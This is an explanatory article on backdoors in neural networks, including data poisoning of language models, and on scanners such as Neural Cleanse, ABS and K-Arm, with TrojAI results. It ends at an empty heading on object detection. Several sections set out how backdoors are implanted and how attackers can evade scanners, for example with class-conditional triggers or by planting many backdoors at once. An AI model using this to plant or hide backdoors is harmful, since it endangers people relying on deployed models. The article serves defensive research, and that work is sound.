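# Backdoors with complex triggers and stealthy implanting, and the limits of scanning neural networks for them

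## Backdoors, triggers and the task of a scanner

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. Backdoors matter because many organisations do not train their own models from scratch. They download a trained network from a public repository, buy one from a vendor or pay another company to train one, and they cannot check the history of the millions or billions of numbers in the file they receive. A scanner is a program that examines such a file and estimates whether it contains a backdoor.

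### The stop sign and the sticker

In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera. The backdoor made the network label a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign. They tried three stickers, each roughly the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that an attacker need not edit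 the image file.

The sticker is the trigger. In general, a trigger is a function *A* that turns a clean input *x* into a triggered input *A(x)*. Here, *A* puts the sticker on the sign. The target *t* is the output the attacker wants, in this case the label "speed limit". In a language model, the target can be a piece of text. Two numbers measure how well a backdoor in a model *f* works, and the attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs for which *f(x)* is the correct label. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which *f(A(x)) = t*.

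Buyers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on clean data they have held back, and accept it if the accuracy is above some threshold. A well-made backdoor passes this check because the held-back data contain no triggered inputs. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. The backdoors were less well hidden in their traffic-sign experiment. The network with the bomb-sticker trigger classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. A careful buyer might have noticed the low accuracy, but would have learned only that the network was weak on speed-limit signs, a fairly common fault in models that nobody has attacked.

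The attacker also picks the trigger so that it will not appear by accident. According to *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, an article from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation so that users do not become suspicious. It can still be a natural object. In the article's example, a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians labels anyone with a military patch as a civilian. A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. A trigger of three by three pixels in 256 shades of grey allows about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, and its possible positions in the image add to the number of combinations.

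Retraining a downloaded model for a new task did not remove the backdoor in the one case that Gu and colleagues tried. They adapted their backdoored network from American to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers on clean Swedish pictures. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while one adapted from a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived but was weaker, since the adapted network still read most signs with the trigger correctly.

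### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can implant a backdoor in four places. The first is the training data, where the attacker adds a few examples that pair the trigger with the target, as Gu and colleagues did, and the model learns the association along with its proper task. The second is the training procedure, where the attacker can change, for instance, how the procedure samples its data; *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) attributes this method to earlier work. The third is the weights, the numbers the model learned, which someone with access to the finished model can edit directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI research program, describes edits to language models that need far fewer examples than further training would. The fourth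 is the architecture, the structure of the computation, where the attacker can add a path that stays idle until the trigger arrives.

Backdoors in the architecture can, unusually, survive complete retraining from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset every weight of a network and retrained it on clean photographs. The architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2%, while an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor fell below 2%. TrojAI nevertheless left this route out of its tests, on the ground that a buyer can compare the delivered network definition with the published one. That is a fair argument for a standard architecture, but buyers may miss the change in practice. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the inserted part.

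Attackers can poison a language model's training data without any access to the developer, because these models learn from text that anyone can put on the web. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, typically 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of documents instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes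 less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so more than twenty times as much clean text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. There too, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate.

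The finding covers only what Anthropic itself calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, and they saw attack success decline slowly when they continued training on clean text. Newer results conflict. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining did survive clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although only one of the two poison designs worked well. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the unpoisoned one 58.3%, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor here too. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share that the 250 documents made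 up for the 13-billion-parameter model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, a round of clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. So experiments show that 250 documents can plant a crude backdoor, but nobody has shown that a backdoor planted this way would still work in the finished assistant that people use.

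No one has publicly confirmed an attack of this kind outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. Childress and colleagues mention a commercial scanner that has flagged suspicious wiring in publicly available models, but no public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate that wiring. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak reassurance, because imperfect scanners can miss backdoors.

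### What a scanner has to do

A scanner receives a model trained by a third party and at most a few clean inputs. It does not get the training data, a record of the training, an example of the trigger or a hint about the target. It must classify the model as clean or backdoored. In practice it returns a score between 0 and 1, and the user sets the threshold for calling the model backdoored. Most scanners use either trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that would act as a trigger, or weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model.

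Two other defences are easy to confuse with scanning. Filtering looks for poisoned examples in the training data. It can help a developer who holds the data but not a customer who receives only the model, which is why TrojAI excluded it from its initial work. Run-time detection examines each input as it reaches the deployed model. STRIP, a well-known example, lays other images over the incoming one and measures how much the prediction varies. If the prediction hardly changes, part of the image may be overriding the rest. Scanning is harder in that the trigger is not available to examine, as it is at run time during an attack, but scanning can stop a bad model before anyone uses it.

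Researchers usually grade scanners by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a scanner gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The first backdoored model outscores all three clean ones, and the other two outscore two each, so the scanner ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly and its ROC-AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

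TrojAI first scored scanners by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues report that the teams then spent much of their time adjusting the confidence of their scores, and learned to clip the extreme ones. The program switched to ROC-AUC to reward scanners for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. But ROC-AUC involves no threshold and doesn't account for how common backdoored models are, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many of a scanner's alarms will be false.

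### The TrojAI program

Much of the evidence on how well scanners work comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. Its aim, according to IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, was to detect attacks "in a completed AI system". Contracted research teams wrote the scanners, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hosted a public leaderboard that outside groups could also enter. A second phase, which began in 2022, added methods for removing backdoors.

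The work ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. Image classifiers came first, in June 2020. Models for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text followed in 2021, then object detectors, malware detectors and agents trained by reinforcement learning, and in April 2024 large language models. For most rounds the organisers prepared three sets of models. They published the first, with the answers, so that teams could build and tune their scanners. They kept the second on NIST's machines, where each scanner had to run unattended and without a network connection, so that no team could look at a test model by hand. They also withheld the third and used it to check for overfitting, because a team could submit about every twelve hours and improve its score by trial and error. Over the years they published fewer training models, in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored.

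TrojAI trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them backdoored. Image classifiers account for 6,790 of the models and the older language tasks for 6,882, but the three rounds on large language models had only 194 in total, about 1% of all the models. TrojAI's results are therefore based on many small classifiers but few of the large language models that now attract most attention.

The test models were also better trained than those a buyer may encounter. A scanner can mistake a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes for a backdoored one, and such false alarms were a problem throughout the program. The organisers therefore made their models as accurate as they could and withheld those that were not accurate enough. This was sensible for an experiment about backdoors, but public repositories don't screen out inaccurate models in this way.

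### Complex triggers and stealthy implanting

The yellow square on the stop sign is a simple trigger, a small, fixed pattern whose presence alone activates the backdoor. A trigger is complex when no such pattern describes the condition that activates the backdoor. It may work only on inputs of one class, only in a certain position or only in a certain colour, or it may change the whole picture, as a sepia filter does. TrojAI's image rounds included triggers of all these types. Complexity here is a property of the input condition and does not indicate how the backdoor got into the model.

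Stealthy implanting means keeping the backdoored model's weights, internal activations and behaviour close to those of a clean model. The traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues were not stealthy in this sense. Their last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was in the picture, and anyone who knew which sticker to show the network could have found them.

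A backdoor can have a complex trigger without being stealthily implanted, and vice versa. An attacker may carefully hide a backdoor triggered by a plain yellow square, or implant one with an elaborate trigger so clumsily that it leaves a detectable trace in the weights. Complex triggers mainly hinder trigger inversion, which assumes the trigger is simple enough to find, while stealthy implanting mainly hinders weight analysis, which assumes the backdoor leaves a trace. An adaptive attacker, who knows the scanner, can design the backdoor to violate whichever of these assumptions the scanner relies on.

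## How a scanner reconstructs a trigger

Trigger inversion works because a backdoor lets a small change to an image produce the attacker's chosen label. Making a clean network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign requires repainting much of the sign, but in a backdoored network a sticker is enough. The scanner does not know which label the attacker chose, so for each label in turn it measures how much of an ordinary image it has to change before the model gives that label. A label that takes unusually little change is probably the target of a backdoor.

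In 2019 *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, turned this idea into a scanner on which most later ones build. The scanner is based on the size of the smallest change that sends inputs of every class to a label *t*. If the model has a backdoor with target *t*, this change cannot be larger than the trigger, because the trigger itself sends those inputs to *t*. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so the smallest change for *t* should be far smaller than the smallest change for any other label.

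### The mask and the pattern

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by two grids of numbers. The pattern *p* holds a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture there. The triggered picture is then, pixel by pixel,

*A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p*

For a yellow square of four by four pixels, *m* is 1 on the square's sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else, and *p* is yellow inside the square. The size of the trigger is the sum of all the mask values, written |*m*|, which is 16 here. Mask values of 0 and 1 are enough to describe the stickers in earlier attacks, but Neural Cleanse also allows values in between so that it can change the mask in small steps.

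For each label *t*, the scanner looks for the *m* and *p* that minimise

*loss(f(A(x)), t) + λ · |m|*

over a set of clean pictures *x*. The loss is low when the model confidently gives the label *t*. Without the second term the search would be pointless, since the scanner could always succeed by covering the whole picture with a photograph of class *t*. The factor λ sets how heavily size counts. Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search, so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean pictures while the mask shrinks as far as it can.

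The scanner searches by gradient descent. It starts with arbitrary values for *m* and *p*, calculates whether slightly increasing each number in them would raise or lower the total, moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. This calculation runs backwards through the network, so the scanner needs the model file, not just the model's outputs.

Repeating the search for every label is slow. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for the full scan, on one graphics card. For larger models, a full scan can take up to 17 days. Because the infected label settles near the top of the ranking after about a dozen steps, they stopped all the searches early and finished only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 chosen at random. This cut the scan to 1.3 hours. K-Arm, a later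 scanner, extends this approach by choosing at each step which label to work on next.

### The outlier test

The search returns one mask for every label, and the scanner then checks whether the smallest is abnormally small. Suppose a model has ten labels whose masks have sizes 12, 60, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90. The median is 79. The distances from the median are 67, 19, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The constant makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, so the index is roughly the number of standard deviations from the median. For the smallest mask it is 67 / (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 6.95. Neural Cleanse flags any label with an unusually small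 mask and an index above 2, so it flags this label and reports the model as backdoored.

Medians work well here because one extreme value hardly changes them. If the scanner used the mean and standard deviation instead, the very small mask would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation, and the same label would score only about 2.8.

If the mask of 12 were 70 instead, as might happen with a trigger spread over the whole picture, the median would still be 79 and the median absolute deviation still 6.5, but that label's index would fall to 9 / 9.64, or about 0.9, and the model would pass. The label with the mask of 60, which nobody has tampered with in this example, has an index of 1.97 in both cases. The scanner would flag it if its mask were one unit smaller.

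Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models. They made four using Gu and colleagues' method, with a white square as the trigger. The other two came from another group and had triggers that covered 7% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were below 2. But in the model with 1,283 labels, the scanner flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one.

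The reconstructed triggers differed from the originals. A square of 16 pixels on handwritten digits came back with a mask of 12, and one of 576 pixels on face photographs came back with a mask of 171. The difference was greater in the two models with large triggers, where originals of 3,481 and 3,598 pixels came back with masks of 311 and 574 that appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked quite different. Yet every reconstructed trigger worked on at least 97.5% of pictures. Any small pattern that activates the backdoor exposes the target label, even if the scanner does not recover the attacker's trigger. A large or complicated trigger therefore protects the attacker only if the model has not also learned to respond to something simpler.

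### Where the search gets stuck

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a shallow dip and never reach the lowest point. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *ABS* on a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. They planted a backdoor with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding a pattern close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding one that looked like a wing, depending only on its random starting values. A wing also makes the network classify a picture as "airplane", but it is a normal feature of that class, so its mask may be no smaller than the masks for other labels. In that case, the outlier test misses the backdoor.

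Detection also depends on how many clean pictures the scanner has. In this experiment, when the trigger covered 6% of the picture, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoored models with all 50,000 training pictures, but only 20% with one picture per class. Many published models come with about one sample picture per class, so the lower figure is closer to what a buyer could expect.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the trouble to the product *m · p*. In the formula for *A(x)*, the effect of a small change in the pattern at a pixel is proportional to the mask there, and the effect of a small change in the mask is proportional to the difference between the pattern and the original picture. So where the mask is close to zero, the search gets almost no information about which colour would help, and where the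 colour is wrong, it gets no useful information about whether to raise the mask. It tends to finish with a mask full of tiny values, many of which it cannot remove without spoiling the trigger.

Tao and colleagues measured how oversized the reconstructed patterns can be. They searched a network for a pattern that would make it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of the test pictures, while their own method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. On larger photographs, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 of 50,000 pixels to make a network classify turtles as kangaroos and succeeded on 28%, while the new method changed 822 and succeeded on 70%. Neither network had a planted backdoor, so these figures do not measure detection, but an error this large on an infected label would easily hide that label from the outlier test.

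Instead of using a mask, their method gives each pixel two numbers, one for brightening and one for darkening. It passes each number through an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, where one end means no change and the other means the largest possible change. The search can settle where the curve is flat, so it tends to leave a pixel alone or change it fully. A single curve from full darkening to full brightening would not work, because "no change" would lie on the steep middle part, where the search is unlikely to stop.

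When Tao and colleagues put this search into K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models with ordinary patch triggers, accuracy rose by only two percentage points, from close to 90%. The gain was more important on WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. Neural Cleanse missed all four public WaNet models, giving them indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while the new search caught all four, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. According to Tao and colleagues, the networks had learned low-level features, such as curly lines, from the warped training pictures, and a small pattern was enough to imitate them. The test covered only four models, and 2.25 is not far above the threshold, but the result suggests that some detection failures that seem to be caused by a complex trigger are actually caused by a weak search.

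Another remedy is to guide the search towards candidates that look like typical triggers. TopoTrigger, a method from TrojAI's SRI team described by Reese and colleagues, penalises candidates made of many scattered pieces. It also repeats the search and rewards each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones, which makes it less likely that every run ends in the same local minimum. A trained classifier then judges the candidates by their shape, colour and effectiveness. The classifier's accuracy grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models, but most buyers could not assemble a collection as large as TrojAI's.

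Text needs a different search because one word can't be changed gradually into another. PICCOLO, by TrojAI's Purdue team, represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these probabilities gradually, and the words that end up with high values become candidate trigger words. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole trigger phrase. On 3,839 models it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

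The best solution for such a list may be a mixture of thousands of words that corresponds to no real word. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the weight is spread. A low temperature pushes the weight onto a single word but makes the optimization landscape so rugged that the search gets stuck. DBS, by the same team, therefore lowers the temperature during the search to narrow the possibilities step by step.

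### Starting from a neuron

Liu and colleagues designed ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) to use information from inside the model. They reasoned that a network has to represent the trigger somewhere, and that a single internal neuron often accounts for most of that representation. If so, a scanner that doesn't have the trigger can activate that neuron directly and see the output change to the target label.

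ABS first runs the model on one clean picture per class and records the activation of every neuron. It then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in the same layer at their recorded values. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture of an airplane. As ABS raises the activation, the output for "car" stays low until the activation gets near 70, where the output jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network classifies the picture as a car. For common types of network, a graph of the output against the activation consists of straight segments, and ABS could in principle calculate it exactly. But the calculation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples the curve instead and takes extra samples wherever it bends.

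Ordinary neurons can raise outputs too, so ABS ranks neurons by how selectively they raise one label's output. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise over all clean pictures, because a trigger should work on every picture, while a normal feature may matter only on some. It then subtracts the second-highest label's rise from the highest, so a neuron that represents a feature shared by two classes ranks lower because it raises both.

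For each of the top ten candidate neurons, ABS uses gradient descent to construct an input pattern that drives the neuron to the suspicious activation, leaves the rest of its layer roughly unchanged and covers few pixels. This usually fails for a benign neuron, because the same parts of a picture influence many neurons at once. When ABS finds a pattern, it stamps the pattern on held-back clean pictures and counts how many change to the target label.

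Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. For nearly all the backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers worked on 90% to 100% of the held-back pictures, and the lowest rate was 77%. Clean models of most kinds scored far lower, but a few reached 80% with patterns that resembled deer antlers. The team also ran ABS on 30 models downloaded from a public collection, without knowing whether they were clean, and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

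Liu and colleagues state that ABS assumes a single neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the target label and that the trigger works on any input. If an attack spreads its effect over a group of neurons, ABS would have to stimulate combinations of them, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

### What inversion takes for granted

The outlier test depends on the trigger being small. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger in a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, and the scanner missed it once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. They could still detect triggers that covered 39% of the picture in a face model with 1,283 labels, and up to 18% in a digit model with ten. They explain that clean labels need larger masks when a model has more labels, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

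Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on trigger size for one type of network that classifies small colour pictures. Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones. They were promoting a rival scanner, which may have biased the comparison. The number of labels cannot explain the gap, since their pictures also had ten classes. The limit has to be measured separately for each kind of model.

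Researchers disagree about whether attackers would use a large trigger. Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large triggers more easily. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, and by then it may be too late for stealth to matter. This reply is convincing for a system that acts without a person watching, but less so when someone inspects the inputs.

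Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed trigger, a single pattern that it can paste unchanged onto every picture. Some attacks produce a different trigger for each input, so there may be no shared pattern to find. The scanner can still succeed if the model has learned a simple feature common to all these triggers, as the WaNet models apparently had.

The search assumes that the trigger works on all inputs, which is false for a class-conditional trigger. If a sticker affects only stop signs, a search for one change that relabels every sign will not find it. Wang and colleagues suggest a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which worked on the one digit-recognition model they tried. Their face model has about 1.6 million such pairs, and at 14.6 seconds each the scan would take about nine months on one GPU. They mention a divide-and-conquer scheme that should need much less computation,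 but they left its evaluation to later work.

**A mask and a pattern can express the trigger.** This assumption rules out some photo filters. A light yellow tint fits the formula, with a mask of 0.3 on every pixel and yellow as the pattern, but on a 32 by 32 pixel picture this mask has a size of 307, against 16 for a small sticker. A filter that raises the contrast does not fit, because it multiplies differences between pixels by more than one, and the factor *1 − m* can never exceed one. A warp does not fit either, because it moves parts of the picture to new places, which no single mask and pattern can do for all pictures.

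ABS handles simple filters with a different formula, in which each new pixel is a weighted mix of the old pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. It reconstructed both Instagram-style filters that Liu and colleagues tried, but they left more complicated transformations to future work. Two later methods, FeatureRE and UNICORN, move part of the search away from the pixels.

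A scanner that searches by following gradients can miss the trigger. This can happen by accident, as when the search found a wing instead of the yellow rectangle, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately. The GRASP attack got past gradient-based scanners by changing how sharply the model's output varies around the trigger.

The outlier test also requires most labels to be clean, whatever the shape of the trigger. If five of the ten labels in the worked example had masks of 12 and the others 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90, the median would be 46 and the infected labels would have an index of only 0.7. Wang and colleagues found that the test could hardly pick out the infected labels once they had infected more than eight of the 43 labels in the traffic-sign model. The search still reconstructed every trigger correctly, and all the infected labels had smaller masks than the clean ones, so a person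 looking at the results could have seen the problem. An attacker can therefore defeat this test with plain white squares by planting many backdoors.

### Results in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list the results of three teams' trigger inversion methods in 17 TrojAI rounds. The best team reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.91 in 15 of those rounds.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best team's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
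| Image classifiers, 2020 to early 2021 | 4 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Language tasks, 2021 to early 2022 | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022 and 2023 | 2 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning agents, 2023 | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1 | 1.00 |

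For network traffic, even the best scanner ranked 29 of 100 pairs of models wrongly, against 8 of 100 at a ROC-AUC of 0.92.

These figures make trigger inversion look better than it is. They cover only the 17 rounds in which Reese and colleagues consider that it worked, which they put at "more than half" of all rounds. They also count only the best team, which hides large differences between teams. In the image round of December 2020, the Purdue team scored 0.92 and the SRI team 0.91, but the team from Indiana University Bloomington scored 0.65 on the same models, barely better than guessing. A buyer who chooses one inversion tool cannot count on it being the best one for the model at hand.

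Reconstructed triggers appear to have contributed little to the perfect scores. For reinforcement learning agents, the SRI team measured how strongly an agent's outputs react to small changes in ordinary observations and trained a classifier on the results. Reese and colleagues note that this approach does not explicitly invert a trigger. For large language models, the SRI team looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well, and the Purdue team's BAIT searched for the target text rather than the trigger. Excluding these three rounds, the best scores run from 0.71 to 0.99, and most lie between 0.91 and 0.96. That is a strong record for image and text classifiers with the kinds of trigger that TrojAI used, but it provides little evidence about triggers designed to violate the assumptions above.

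Reese and colleagues also list limits of inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, though they measure size by the trigger's effect on the model's internal features, not by pixels. It also needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning. In one object-detection round, scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have taken 50 hours per model on average. The limit was ten minutes, which the purpose-built ODSCAN could meet.

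They also warn that inversion can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target label. The one direct test by Wang and colleagues suggests that this is a bigger problem for repair than for detection. They planted nine white squares, in different positions, in one traffic-sign model. A single run found only one of the squares, which was enough to show that the model had a backdoor, but it took three rounds of scanning and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

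A better search does not solve the remaining problem, which is that some triggers look like normal features of the data. If an attacker chose a wing-like shape as the trigger for "airplane", a scanner could reconstruct it perfectly, but the pattern alone would not show whether anyone had planted it.

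## Triggers that work only under certain conditions

A search for a universal trigger, one that works on every class, can miss even a small, plain patch if the patch works only on some pictures. TrojAI's test designers built many backdoors of this type, and much of the work on faster searching was a response to them.

### Conditions on class, place and colour

TrojAI's early image models classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs, and the usual trigger is a coloured polygon. A class-conditional trigger might make the model read signs of class 2 as class 3, while signs of every other class keep their correct labels. A spatial trigger might work only on the bottom left of the sign. A spectral trigger depends on colour, so a red polygon might activate the backdoor when a blue one of the same shape would not. The designers also counted filters that recolour the whole picture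 as spectral triggers.

A model may not learn such a condition from triggered examples alone. If the polygon appears in training only on class 2 signs labeled "class 3", the model can learn the simpler rule that a polygon means class 3. Reese and colleagues explain that the designers therefore also put the trigger on signs of other classes and kept their correct labels, so that the model had to learn the link between source and target.

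These counterexamples also defeat a universal search. Suppose a traffic-sign model has 43 classes and a polygon that works on only one of them. Even if the scanner stamps the exact polygon on pictures from the 42 non-target classes, only one class, or about 2.4% of the pictures, changes its label. Neural Cleanse requires a pattern that works on more than 99%, so it has to enlarge the mask until the pattern relabels the other 41 classes too. The mask for the target label may then be about as large as those for clean labels, in which case the outlier test won't flag it.

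Spatial conditions cause a different problem, because Neural Cleanse puts its mask at a fixed position in the picture, while TrojAI's spatial triggers depend on the position relative to the sign. If the signs appear in different places, a patch that lands on the bottom left of one sign lands on the street beside another. A colour condition is probably less of an obstacle, because the search adjusts the colour anyway. However, a polygon of the right shape but the wrong colour may give no indication that the search is close to the trigger.

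Some TrojAI models have up to four triggers, each with a source class and a target class. Two triggers can share a source class, so that a red polygon makes the model label class 2 as class 3 and a blue one makes it label class 2 as class 4. Reese and colleagues note that this makes the triggers harder to find and tell apart, though finding one is enough to expose the model as backdoored. The designers stopped at four because more triggers would have caused more accidental misclassifications.

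### The cost of searching pair by pair

If a scanner searches every pair of source and target labels separately, the number of searches grows roughly with the square of the number of classes.

| Model | Classes | Searches for a universal trigger | Searches for source-target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, first round | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A TrojAI model from the second round | 23 | 23 | 506 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
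| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a model with 23 classes in 15 hours. A pairwise scan of a single ImageNet model took about two weeks.

Shen and colleagues found that a scanner often discards the right label when it uses Wang and colleagues' shortcut of finishing only the searches that look most promising after a few steps. In one TrojAI model with 14 labels, the scanner had time to finish only five searches. After ten steps, the true target's mask was still larger than those of most other labels, so the scanner dropped it. With this shortcut, the scanner classified only 58% of models correctly on average across the first four TrojAI rounds.

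Their own scanner, K-Arm, makes no final choice at the start about which searches to pursue. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler who has to divide his coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Each "arm" is one search, either for a universal trigger or for a trigger between one pair of classes. The 43-class model has 1,849 arms, 43 for universal triggers and 1,806 for pairs of classes.

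K-Arm first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation. In each round, it tries to find a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the pictures. After this warm-up, it works on one arm at a time, choosing the arm with the highest score in 70% of the rounds and a random arm in the other 30%. The score combines how quickly the mask has been shrinking with how small it is now. Speed counts for more at the beginning, when all the masks are large, and size later. A clean label's mask may shrink quickly at first but soon stops, and the true target can then get a higher score. On TrojAI models, K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest mask ends up below a fixed size of 300.

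Random choice offers little protection when there are many arms. With 1,849 arms, K-Arm would choose a particular neglected arm at random about once in 6,200 rounds, and the warm-up alone would take 3,698 rounds. Shen and colleagues therefore added a quick check that removes most arms before the warm-up. For each pair of classes, the check runs the model on clean pictures of the source class and keeps the pair only if the target label's score is in the top quarter of all labels on at least 90% of the pictures. They reasoned that implanting a backdoor teaches the model to associate the source class's ordinary features with the target label, which raises the target's score even without the trigger. In TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, the check cut the average scanning time from about 1,770 seconds to 140 and lowered accuracy from 79% to 78%.

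Searching by pairs also produces more false alarms, because some classes look so similar that a small patch turns one into the other even in a clean model. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and compares the results. Between two similar classes, a small patch usually works both ways, whereas a class-conditional backdoor normally lets a small patch work in only one direction. With this comparison, accuracy rose to about 90%.

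Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. The reduction depends heavily on the number of classes. In Shen and colleagues' measurements, K-Arm took 56% less time than Neural Cleanse on the five-class models of the first round. In the next three rounds, it took 204 to 341 seconds per model, about 99% less than Neural Cleanse, which took more than 30,000 seconds. Shen and colleagues also tested 13 ImageNet models, six of which had class-conditional backdoors. K-Arm and ABS both classified all 13 correctly, but K-Arm took a little over an hour per model and ABS took four and a half days.

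K-Arm would probably have missed some backdoors even with a longer time limit. Shen and colleagues followed 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds and recorded how often the true target had the smallest mask. It did in 60% to 70% of the models after the warm-up and in about 90% at the end. In the remaining tenth, the true target never had the smallest mask.

### Object detection

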